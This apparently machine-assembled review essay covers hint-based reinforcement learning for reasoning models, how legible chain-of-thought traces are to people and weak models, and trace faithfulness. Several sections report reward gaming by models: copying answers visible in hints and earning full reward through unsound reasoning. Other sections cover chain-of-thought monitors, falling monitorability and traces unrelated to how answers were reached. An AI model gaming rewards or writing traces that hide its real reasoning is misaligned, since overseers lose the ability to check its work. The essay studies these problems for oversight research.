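Giving the model the first two steps turns a problem that rarely teaches it anything into one that nearly always does. The openings of real solutions have a similar effect. In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) raised a model's success rate on hard MATH problems from 9.1% with no hint to 79.0% with the full solution.

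But while step 2 is in the prompt, the model practises only steps 3 and 4, which it could mostly do already. Training doesn't make the text of the hint more likely, so when the opening shrinks to step 1, success falls back to 1.3% unless the model has learned from other problems to find a step like step 2. The longest opening ends in 14, which is the answer, so a model can earn the full reward by copying the last number it sees.

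### Four ways to set the schedule

*QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shortens the hints on a fixed schedule. It uses problems that the student rarely solved and takes the hints from the final write-up of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, not from its long thinking. The prompt contains the first 50% of the write-up for 100 training steps and the first 25% for the next 1,900.

Their main student was Nemotron-1.5B, a small model specialized for mathematics. Its average on five competition tests rose from 53.1% to 63.3%. Of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the number it failed in all 32 attempts fell from 11 to 5. However, most of the gain in average accuracy may not need hints. *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 60.4% for the same student after 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning without hints.

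A fixed schedule gives every problem the same share of its solution, even if the model no longer needs it. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO), adjust the share for each problem:

1. Cut the reference solution into segments and start with none of them in the prompt.
2. In each pass through the problems, have the model make four attempts without help, and use these for ordinary reinforcement learning.
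3. If all four fail, show one more segment in the next pass. If any succeeds, show one fewer.
4. Where there is a hint, have the model make four more attempts with it. If one of them scores higher than every unaided attempt, fine-tune the model on it with the hint deleted from the prompt, much as in STaR's retry.

Qwen2.5-3B averaged 26.8% on four mathematics tests after this training, compared with 19.7% after reinforcement learning without hints. The gain was 11.2 points on MATH but only 0.8 on the much harder AIME.

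Some of the improvement may come from the model learning to present an answer. The hinted prompt also contains a failed attempt and its accuracy and format scores. In one printed example, the failed attempt had the right answer, but not in the required box. On GPQA-Diamond, the model scored 11.4% before training and 14.7% after. Both scores are far below chance, which again suggests missing or unreadable answers.

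RGPO also does less fading than its description suggests, and mainly adds help after failure. Training started without hints and lasted three passes, so the most fading a problem could undergo was to gain a segment in the second pass and lose it in the third.

In AutoScaffold, a teacher model, GPT-5.5, decides how much of the opening of each solution the student sees. Every ten training steps, the teacher reads statistics and some of the student's attempts, then adjusts the length of these openings. At step 100 of one run, the student, Nemotron-1.5B, had failed all eight attempts on 575 of 2,560 problems. The teacher lengthened the openings for those problems by 10 or 20 percentage points, up to 50% of the solution. It shortened the openings by 5 points for problems the student solved more than half the time and by 10 for problems it always solved.

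The average opening grew from 28.7% of the solution to 33.7% by step 100, then shrank to 26.7% by the end. The student reached 62.4% after 350 steps. QuestA's student had reached 61.1% after 1,100 steps but finished with a higher score than this student, so the teacher model's clearest benefit is faster training.

PieceHint, the method in the puzzle-pieces paper, removes hints based on how many times a problem has come up, whether or not the model is solving it. GPT-4 splits each solution into steps and rates each step from 1 to 5 for novelty, difficulty and how much later steps depend on it. The hardest problems start with their three highest-rated steps as hints. They lose the lowest-rated remaining hint every second time they come up, so none remain after six appearances.

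The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on tests without hints. QuestA and the first AutoScaffold row use the same tests, but the other rows use different tests, so they can't be compared with these two.

| Method | Student | Before training | Reinforcement learning without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestA | Nemotron-1.5B | 53.1 | 60.4 | 63.3 |
| AutoScaffold | Nemotron-1.5B | 53.1 | 60.4 | 62.4 |
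| AutoScaffold | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 65.8 | 68.7 | 70.1 |
| RGPO | Qwen2.5-3B | 16.1 | 19.7 | 26.8 |
| PieceHint | R1's 7B student | 53.4 | 58.8 | 62.9 |

PieceHint raised Nemotron-1.5B from 55.5% to 62.6% on six tests. But the "no hints" scores in that comparison are identical to the untrained model's, so the gain includes any improvement that reinforcement learning would have produced without hints.

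### Openings, key steps and general advice

Developers can make a hint of any length by showing only the opening of a solution, and the hint is correct if the solution is. But the opening may cover only routine work. Fang and colleagues split the farm puzzle into seven steps. The model solved it in 6.2% of attempts when shown the three steps before G = C, and in 28.1% when shown only G = C.

Nemotron-1.5B scored 62.6% across six tests when trained with selected solution steps as hints, compared with 60.4% when the hint was the first 25% of the solution and 56.5% when it was the first 50%. The advantage over the 25% hint is uncertain because another comparison in the same paper gives 58.8% for the same model with nominally the same kind of hint, 1.6 points lower than the result here.

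The content of the hints may also matter less than this comparison suggests. The student still reached 50.6% on the 2024 AIME when given contradictory hints, compared with 54.5% with good hints and 44.0% before training.

An abstract hint names an idea without carrying it out. For x⁴ − 3x² + 1 = 0, the hint might be to substitute t = x², with the algebra left to the model. Abstract hints leave the model more to practise, and the same hint can help with many problems. They are also shorter. Agrawal and colleagues recommend the shortest hint that produces some successes, because their correction for hints gets noisier as hints get longer.

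Some evidence favours abstract hints. Phan and colleagues list a score of 21.8% for HINT, which gives heuristic advice, and 19.5% for QuestA's solution openings with the same student, but the two methods also differ in other ways. The high-level hints tried on very hard AIME problems, described earlier, did not prevent a fall in pass@128.

In mathematics, AutoScaffold combined openings with general notes, such as a reminder to check that the final answer is the quantity the problem asks for. At step 100, the student failed every attempt on 21.6% of problems with the notes and 22.7% without them, so the notes made little difference there.

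General advice worked better in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. A 1.5-billion-parameter student completed 93.9% of tasks after training with strategies from the teacher, compared with 86.7% without them. In one run, the student kept trying to heat objects with the coffee machine or the stove, and the teacher's advice was to use the microwave. That fact helps with every heating task, whereas competition problems share fewer such facts.

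Advice that a teacher model invents can also be wrong or unhelpful. When Zhang and colleagues stopped testing each new strategy before use, the success rate fell to 79.8%, lower than the rate after training with no strategies.

### Relying on hints that never go away

Phan and colleagues trained one model with the complete solution always in the prompt. The model could copy the answer, so its reward rose quickly while its responses shrank to a few tokens. It did poorly without the solution.

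A simulation reproduced the issue. Each hard problem in it requires four difficult decisions, each with 16 options and one right choice, so guessing produces a correct chain with probability 1 in 65,536. Reinforcement learning without hints solved none of the new hard problems. Training with the full solution always visible solved 1%, the rate expected from guessing among 100 answers, and RGPO solved 99.5%. However, the same difficult decisions recur across the simulated problems, so a single success teaches the model more than it would in real mathematics.

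Showing the student only a short opening of each solution seems to create much less dependence. QuestA's student still saw 25% of each solution at the end of training and did well without it. Adding a final stage with no hints did not improve its performance further.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that such success isn't guaranteed, because training on hinted prompts improves the model's answers to those prompts, and any improvement on the original problems depends on the two kinds of answer being similar. They found that methods that ignore differences between the two did worse than reinforcement learning without hints for students with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Phan and colleagues also found that QuestA gave Qwen2.5-3B no advantage in their comparison. But Nemotron-1.5B, which is just as small, did improve, so its specialist training may matter more than its size.

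Their remedy, Off-Context GRPO, gives less credit to a success that the hint made likely. For each token of a hinted attempt, it uses the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid g(x), y_{<t})}$$

where *x* is the original problem, *g(x)* is the problem with its hint, and π_old is the model that wrote the attempt. If the model succeeds with probability *p* without the hint and *q* with it, then in an idealised version of the method successes get an average weight of *p/q* and failures (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). In the farm puzzle with two steps shown, *p* is about 1% and *q* is 64%, so a success counts for 0.016 and a failure for 2.75.

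The model would then learn mostly from attempts that failed despite the hint. This protects against reliance on hints but also removes most of the benefit of the extra successes the hints were meant to supply. The method still raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score by 3.9 points over ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Gradual or sudden withdrawal

The classroom research predicts that withdrawing hints gradually will work better than withdrawing them abruptly. The available comparisons mostly test instead whether reducing or limiting hints works better than keeping them in full. The figures are accuracy or success rates in per cent, tested without hints.

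| Comparison | Hints kept in full | Hints reduced or limited |
|---|---|---|
| QuestA: 50% openings throughout, or 25% after step 100 | 60.3 | 63.3 |
| PieceHint: selected steps kept, or removed one by one | 60.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoScaffold, household tasks: strategies in every prompt, or in at most half | 86.0 | 93.9 |
| RGPO, simulated hard problems: full solution always, or adjusted to success | 1.0 | 99.5 |

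Reducing the hints during training gives better results in each comparison, but not always because the amount changes over time. QuestA's better run spent 95% of its training on 25% openings, and no run used 25% from the start. The result may therefore show only that 25% is a better amount than 50%, as the comparison of openings by Fang and colleagues also suggests. PieceHint's advantage of 1.8 points is hardly larger than the gap between its two results for a 25% opening. The household result shows that a student needs practice without help, but either a schedule or a random mixture of prompts could provide it.

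Another of AutoScaffold's household experiments comes closest to testing sudden withdrawal. At several points between steps 20 and 80, Zhang and colleagues continued training for 20 more steps with revised strategies, the old strategies or none. The revised strategies gave the best result every time, so removing all help at once was worse than adapting it. However, many revisions rewrote the advice or added to it, and 20 steps is a short test.

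QuestA shortens the partial solution only once, from 50% to 25%, which is hardly gradual, and this schedule produced the highest score for Nemotron-1.5B on those five tests. A proper test of gradual withdrawal would compare removing the same openings in stages with removing them all at once, keeping the total number of hinted attempts equal, much as the classroom studies kept the number of missing steps equal.

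### What people still supervise

A model given a partial solution as a hint writes the rest itself, so it doesn't learn to copy a person's skipped steps. The person's reasoning sets only the starting point. The opening can also come from another model, and in QuestA and in AutoScaffold's experiments with Nemotron it came from DeepSeek-R1.

With a hint, a model can still reach the right answer without proving it. In one problem printed in QuestA, the task is to find the possible values of f(1000), where f is a function on the positive integers that satisfies a complicated equation. The hint states, without proof, that applying f twice returns the original number and that f leaves every odd number unchanged. The model only has to work out that f(1000) can be any even number. Most of the work in a full proof is proving the hint's two statements, and the model can earn the reward without doing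 that.

In mathematics, all these methods reward the final answer, sometimes along with its format, so an unsound continuation can receive full reward. Phan and colleagues give an example that asks for the smallest perfect square above 1 whose number of divisors is also a perfect square. The accepted response brings in perfect numbers, which are irrelevant, then multiplies 4 by 9 to get 36 and confirms that 36 has nine divisors. It never rules out 4, 9, 16 or 25. Because the answer is right, the method would fine-tune the model on this argument as if the model had produced it without help.

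Testing without hints would not catch such reasoning. Zhang and colleagues track their student's unaided accuracy on 200 held-out problems, which rose from 28.8% at step 80 to 38.3% at step 160. This is a good check for reliance on hints, but it also grades final answers. Overseers could grade the steps in a sample of rewarded continuations, starting with those that followed the longest openings, where copying is easiest. People could also audit the reasons AutoScaffold's teacher records for changing the hints, although the method is designed to run without human review.

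## Whether people and weaker models can follow the traces

Overseers can check a model's steps only if they can follow them. People and weak models don't seem to find the same traces easy to follow. In one study, DeepSeek-R1's traces worked best for training but got the lowest ratings from people. In another, R1's traces were among the most useful to weak models. Neither study included solutions written by people, so neither can show whether human-written traces would be easier to follow.

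### A model that switched languages

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model by rewarding it for correct final answers and for separating its reasoning from its answer, without giving it written solutions to copy. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that the model mixed the languages because the base model had learned mostly from text in those two.

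That explains which languages appeared, but rewarding only the answer seems to have made the mixing worse. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter student of R1 with reinforcement learning. Unless the reward also covered language, the student's traces increasingly mixed languages during training.

Mixed languages are a fairly mild obstacle, because the trace can be translated. Translation can't restore skipped steps, which Emmons and colleagues score separately from legibility.

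### Making R1 readable

To build R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on several thousand readable traces. The traces came from R1-Zero, and DeepSeek kept only those with correct answers and a readable format. People rewrote some in a natural, conversational style, a model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. In DAIL, by contrast, the model puts an expert's argument into words.

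The rewritten traces used "I" more often, while R1-Zero's mostly used "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek's motive was mainly commercial, since users find first-person reasoning more engaging. The company acknowledges that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

DeepSeek then added a reward for keeping to one language during reinforcement learning:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

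A 200-word English trace with 20 Chinese words would score 0.9. The reward doesn't measure clarity, so English nonsense would score 1.

The table gives percentage accuracy at each stage. CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
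| Base model fine-tuned on the readable traces | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Base model fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| The same, after more reinforcement learning (R1) | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The fall from 77.9% to 59.0% on the AIME may not be due to readability, because the model in the second row had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The readable traces raised its accuracy by 43 points from the base model's 15.6%.

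The finished R1 did slightly better than R1-Zero on the AIME and much better at programming, but worse on the olympiad and the science questions. Making the traces more readable could have caused some of that loss. But R1's training also included writing and general conversation, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

The experiment with the 7-billion-parameter student is a fairer test, because only the language reward differed between the two runs. With the reward, the student kept to one language throughout. Its accuracy was about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in programming. Keeping to one language therefore seems to reduce accuracy very little, at least for one small model.

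### Traces that people rated

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compares how well traces train models with how well people can follow them. The questions give a few dated facts about a person and ask what was true at the same time as something else, such as which team a player belonged to while holding another job. Each answer depends on only one or two of the facts.

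They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four kinds of trace. R1 wrote the first kind. GPT-4o-mini wrote the second and third, which were summaries of R1's traces and explanations of R1's answers. A program produced the fourth by picking out the relevant facts. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for every fine-tuned model except Qwen3-8B. The program's traces were always correct, but they generally gave lower accuracy than the other three kinds.

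The researchers then recruited 100 people and showed each of them five examples of a single kind of trace. After each example, participants rated statements about the trace from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At the end, they rated their workload from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

| Item | R1's traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
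| There were no major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The reasoning fits the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Participants rated R1's traces worst on every statement and the program's traces, which trained models poorly, best on nearly all of them. R1's average of 3.4 is still above the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned slightly towards agreeing that they could follow its reasoning.

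There is reason for some caution about these numbers. Bhambri and colleagues call them medians, but medians of whole-number ratings would end in .0 or .5, so they are presumably averages. The differences in mental demand between R1's traces and the summaries or explanations were not statistically significant, which is surprising because they exceeded 1.7 points on a five-point scale.

Length could explain much of the result. The summaries were limited to 100 words, while R1's traces are often very wordy. Bhambri and colleagues don't report how long each kind was. Most of a long trace is redundant when the question needs only one or two facts. Readers who could have answered the question themselves may have found the extra text tiresome, as the Shakespeare experts did with their notes.

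The ratings for missing steps suggest that participants were responding to their overall impression of the text. They rated summaries of R1's traces as having fewer gaps than the traces themselves, although a summary should contain no more of the reasoning than the original. They may have lost track of the reasoning in the long traces, or disliked reading them and so marked them down on every item. Researchers could test the effect of length by asking people to rate R1's traces alongside equally long traces of other kinds.

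Bhambri and colleagues recommend using traces only to improve the model and writing separate explanations for users. Separate explanations may suit a customer who wants to understand an answer, but they help an overseer only if they reflect how the model reached it.

### Finishing another model's trace

A weak model can't usefully fill in a questionnaire, but researchers can test whether it makes use of a trace. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, show a weak model the first part of a strong model's trace and have it finish the problem. They call the result transfer utility. Suppose two strong models solve the same problem, and a weak model tries to continue each of their traces from four points:

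| Share of the trace shown | Continuing trace A | Continuing trace B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | wrong | wrong |
| 50% | right | wrong |
| 75% | right | wrong |
| 100% | right | right |
| *Transfer utility* | *0.75* | *0.25* |

Trace A gives the weak model enough to go on by the halfway point. Trace B helps only once it is complete, perhaps because it leaves the main work to a leap near the end. The actual measure uses steps of 2% and averages over many traces:

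$$\text{transfer utility} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mu(x)$$

Here *X* is the set of percentages, and *μ(x)* is the weak models' average accuracy after seeing the first *x* per cent of a trace. A second measure is how evenly the weak models' first successes are spread along the traces. It is low if the first success nearly always comes at the same point, which would happen if a strong model always gave the answer in its opening sentence.

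The researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission puzzles. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. The table ranks the strong models by trace length, from shortest to longest, and by transfer utility, from highest to lowest.

| Strong model | Accuracy | Length rank | Transfer rank |
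|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 5 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| R1's 32B student | 68% | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 7 | 6 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 7 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 2 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 9 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, and conclude that the best-performing models rank lowest in transfer utility. This is roughly true of the two GPT-OSS models, but Kimi-K2-Thinking ranks third in accuracy and first in transfer utility, and R1 is close behind it on both.

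The correlation between the ranks in the table is only about −0.17, which could easily arise by chance among 12 models. The paper's confidence interval, from −0.42 to −0.36, is far too narrow for a comparison of 12 models, presumably because the paper treats many traces from the same model as independent evidence.

Trace length predicts transfer much better. The four models with the longest traces take the top four places for transfer, and the reported correlation between length and transfer is 0.68. The ranking stays similar after adjusting for length, so length isn't the whole explanation. The rankings also agreed well with the originals, with an average correlation of 0.84, when the researchers used only the text before the answer first appeared. This shows that the weak models aren't merely copying an answer that appears early in a long trace.

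The accuracy figures may also understate the ability of wordy models. Each model could write at most 8,192 tokens, and OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716, so some of its longer attempts probably reached the limit before they were finished. A higher limit might raise the accuracy of the models that rank highest for transfer and weaken the negative correlation further.

These results also come from fairly easy problems, while overseers most need help with harder ones. The researchers measured transfer only on problems that all 12 models had solved, to make the comparison fair.

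R1's traces did well with weaker models but badly with human readers. The two studies used different tasks and compared R1's traces with different alternatives, but length could explain both results. A weak model may benefit when a long trace spells out routine steps, while a person who doesn't need those steps still has to read past them. Traces that help weaker models follow the reasoning also aren't always the best for training. When researchers compared gpt-oss-120b and a version of R1 as teachers, student models learned more from gpt-oss-120b.

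### Catching wrong answers

A monitor has to notice when a trace is wrong, which is a different task from finishing a correct one, so Roytburg and colleagues had small models judge whether traces were correct. Some of the wrong traces were natural failures. In others, a larger model had inserted a mistake partway through and carried it to the end. The inserted mistakes allow a fairer comparison, because natural failures come from problems of varying difficulty.

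In mathematics, monitors did better on traces from models that ranked higher for transfer. With Phi-3-Mini as the monitor, the correlation between transfer and precision (the share of flagged traces that were wrong) was 0.90 for inserted mistakes and 0.87 for natural ones. Adjusting for length lowered the correlations to 0.84 and 0.48, and with so few models the 0.48 could be due to chance.

Individual models differed greatly. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of wrong traces that the monitor caught. A perfect monitor would score 1.

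| Model that wrote the traces | Inserted mistakes | Natural mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.901 | 0.846 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.832 | 0.470 |

A monitor that works well on planted errors can therefore do much worse on real ones. The most accurate model's real errors were the hardest of these three to catch.

On the law-school puzzles with inserted mistakes, higher transfer again went with fewer false alarms, but monitors didn't catch more of the wrong traces. In science, no link remained after the adjustment for length. Roytburg and colleagues think that small monitors can recheck a line of algebra but not a chemistry claim they have never learned. They also warn that these correlations don't show that raising transfer would improve monitoring.

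### Gibberish that came from the host

Some traces are hard to read because they are nonsense. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) had R1 answer 100 science questions three times each and used GPT-4o to grade the traces, with higher grades for less legible text. The average grade was 4.30, and 29.4% of traces scored above 7.

A researcher who uses the name nostalgebraist repeated the test in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. Jose had sent his requests to Targon, one of several companies that host R1, and nostalgebraist sent the same questions to another, Novita. The average grade fell to 2.28, and no trace scored above 5. R1 also got fewer answers wrong, 28.8% compared with 40.3% through Targon. On the questions with the worst original traces, it got 48% wrong through Novita and 78% through Targon.

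This suggests that much of the gibberish came from a faulty setup at the host rather than from R1's training. In a reply, Jose found the argument convincing and agreed that the paper doesn't support some of its claims. Jose still thinks the paper's results for Qwen models may be less affected, but isn't confident. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and warns about relying on a model to grade it.

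OpenAI's o3 is a stronger case. *The unintelligibility is ours* gives "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" as an example of what o3 learned to write. Its explanation is that o3's wording drifted because nothing in training rewarded it for writing like a person. An efficient private code would be unlikely to repeat a word. The drift explanation also fits R1-Zero's mixed languages, though neither case tests it directly.

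### Rewards, authorship and length

Reinforcement learning can make traces harder to read by changing their wording, as DeepSeek's experiment with the language reward shows, and by making them longer. R1-Zero's traces grew much longer during training, and the model came to use reflective words such as "wait" and "check" five to seven times as often. If a person struggled with one of its traces, the cause might have been the mixed languages, the length or both.

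Whether the student wrote its own training traces is a separate question from whether readers can follow them. R1-Zero learned from its own attempts, but the rewards determined which ones it imitated. A model fine-tuned on its own unguided traces should keep writing much as it did before, but the earlier experiments with such traces measured accuracy, not readability. Readers might prefer the shorter solution-guided traces, although training on them did more harm.

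### What developers report about newer models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, in an assessment reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*. If denser text means that each sentence contains more of the reasoning, it may be a particular problem for weak monitors, which got less help from shorter traces in the experiments by Roytburg and colleagues.

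OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra is about monitorability, which is different from whether people and weaker models can follow the traces. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card on a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models. Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

According to the passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the measure is how much incriminating information a trace contains about the model's misbehaviour. A trace in clear English would score badly if it left that information out. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that OpenAI has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. The decline in Astra's score is a reason to rely less on monitors that read its traces, but it doesn't show that people can't understand the traces.

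### Training for legibility

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train for legibility directly. They found that rewarding a model only for correct answers could make its solutions to grade-school mathematics problems harder to check. To address this, they trained a strong model, the prover, in a game with a small one, the verifier. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, while the prover learns to write solutions that the verifier will accept, correct ones in one role and wrong ones in the other.

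As training went on, people with limited time became better at checking the honest prover's solutions, although only a small model had trained it. However, accuracy improved less than it did when the reward was for correctness alone. Grade-school problems are also a favourable case, because both the small model and the people could follow every step.

Later work has not shown that the method extends to long reasoning traces. *Beyond Correctness*, a 2026 method, uses transfer between models in training and makes the trained model more capable, but Roytburg and colleagues note that it doesn't show an effect on legibility. They suggest having a weaker model continue traces during reinforcement learning, but they haven't tried it. Training with ordinary reward models is unlikely to make traces more legible, because the scores three of them gave to correct traces were almost unrelated to transfer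 utility.

Rewarding transfer could also lead models to state the answer early, since that is the simplest way to help a weak model finish a problem. The measure of how evenly successes are spread would detect only some of these cases. Training might also produce longer traces, because these tend to help weak models, but people could find them more tiring to read. Before using such a reward for oversight, developers could ask people to finish the problems from the same partial traces. This would test people and weak models on the same task, which neither the ratings nor the weak-model experiments did.

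## Whether the traces show what produced the answer

A trace can be easy to follow and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. There is a clear example from STaR, an early method in which a model retries failed problems with the answer as a hint. In one question, Billy bought coffee while waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the model had to answer where he might have been. The model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, then concluded that the answer was a train station. The hint in its prompt was "train station", so the answer presumably came from the hint.

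Zelikman and colleagues also found traces that only restated the question, which they called "opaque and unexplanatory" even if they were useful to the model. Still, when 20 people ranked explanations of correct answers, they were 74% more likely to prefer the trained model's explanations over human ones. The human explanations were a weak comparison, since one gave "Health complications" as the reason that "forgetting" is the opposite of remembering. The participants also judged how well each explanation justified the answer, not whether it showed how the model reached it.

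A brief search found no experiment that trains the same model separately on human-written traces and on its own, then compares how faithful the resulting traces are. *Hint Tuning* compares a model's own traces with a stronger model's, but it reports accuracy and length, not faithfulness. The available evidence on the central question is therefore indirect.

Some of the evidence comes from older studies of student models trained on another model's traces. *SCOTT* (2023) measured how much a student's trace helped a second model predict the student's answer. *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation* (2024) used the same measure to compare five training methods. The traces raised prediction accuracy by 36 points under the best method and by 3 under the worst, so the training method can matter a great deal. But a trace also scores well on this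 measure if it reveals the answer.

### Traces copied from other problems

Puduppully and colleagues tested how much a model's accuracy depends on the content of its traces. They trained small models from scratch on iGSM, a set of synthetic word problems whose steps a program can check, and changed only the traces. One model learned from valid traces and another from traces that belonged to different problems. Others learned from traces in which the researchers had scrambled the tokens of the opening sentences. Another model learned to answer without a trace.

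The table gives accuracy in per cent. The training problems had up to 15 operations. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Everything shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
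| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model trained on swapped traces answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, although none of the traces it wrote was valid. The model without traces (last row) did better, at 88%. Most of the familiar problems are short, and a model can solve short ones without writing anything down, so the 82% score does not show that traces are useless. The swapped model got nearly every problem with up to four operations right, but only a fifth of those with fifteen. A model can evidently write a fluent, irrelevant trace when it doesn't need one.

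Shuffled traces did help. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, the model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model without traces solved, and again none of its traces was valid. The shuffled sentences still contain the names and values from the missing steps, so the model may do useful computation there in a form that no reader can follow. Much of the benefit may also come from the rest of the trace, which the researchers left intact.

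Swapped traces worked better in maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues, where models trained on them did well even on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differ because harder iGSM problems need more sequential steps, while the unfamiliar mazes were different but not longer. If so, the content of a trace matters most when a problem takes more computation than the model can do without writing. Overseers would then have more reason to rely on traces for long problems than for short ones.

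### Right answers with wrong steps

For the model trained only on valid traces, the share of correct answers with invalid traces rose with problem length, from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% on the hardest problems. Doubling the amount of training barely changed this.

Some of the increase is due to iGSM's unusual arithmetic. All calculations are modulo 23, so quantities can take only 23 values, and unrelated quantities are often equal. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A step that added the manatees instead of the glands would be invalid, but the total would still be right. At 23 operations, 377 correct answers had a trace in which some step used the wrong quantities. In 234 of them the value was still right, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error. With ordinary arithmetic, many of these answers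 would probably be wrong, and the gap between right answers and valid traces would be smaller.

An invalid trace can also be faithful. If the model really did add the manatees, the trace is an accurate record of a mistake.

Puduppully and colleagues argue that a correct answer becomes weaker evidence of a valid derivation as problems get harder than those in training, even when every training trace was valid and the model had no reason to conceal anything. They don't conclude that traces don't matter. Valid training traces made the models much better at long problems, and a model may reason usefully in its internal activations while writing an invalid trace. Their experiments don't measure whether a trace records the computation behind the answer.

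A trace that contains only necessary steps also doesn't prove that the model planned it. Earlier researchers saw a sign of planning in the fact that iGSM models compute only the quantities a question needs, but the training traces had the same property. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces at 15 operations left out the unnecessary ones, compared with 99.9% after normal training. A model trained on an expert's solutions could likewise learn to leave out unnecessary steps without learning how the expert judged which steps were needed.

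### Two measures based on behaviour

A program can't check ordinary traces in this way, so researchers change a model's input and look at how its answers change. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses one such measure for faithfulness and another for monitorability.

For faithfulness, a second model acts as predictor. It sees a question and the first model's answer, and has to predict the first model's answer to a similar question. For example, the new question may describe the same patient with a higher genetic risk of diabetes. The predictor tries this with and without the trace from the original question. If its accuracy is *a*, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the trace provides:

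$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{a_{\text{with trace}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

With traces from Qwen3-8B, prediction accuracy rose from 68.3% to 77.8%. That is 9.5 points out of a possible 31.7, or about 30%.

For monitorability, the researchers add a misleading cue to the question, such as a sentence claiming that most colleagues believe the answer is A. A monitor then reads only the trace and judges whether the cue influenced the answer. The difficulty is that the model would sometimes have chosen A anyway, and nobody can tell which answers the cue caused. The score gets round this by comparing totals. Here are invented results for 100 attempts with the cue and 100 without it:

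| | No cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that answer A | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Answers of A that the monitor flags | – | 30 of 60 |
| Attempts the monitor rightly leaves alone | 90 of 100 | 36 of the 40 that resisted the cue |

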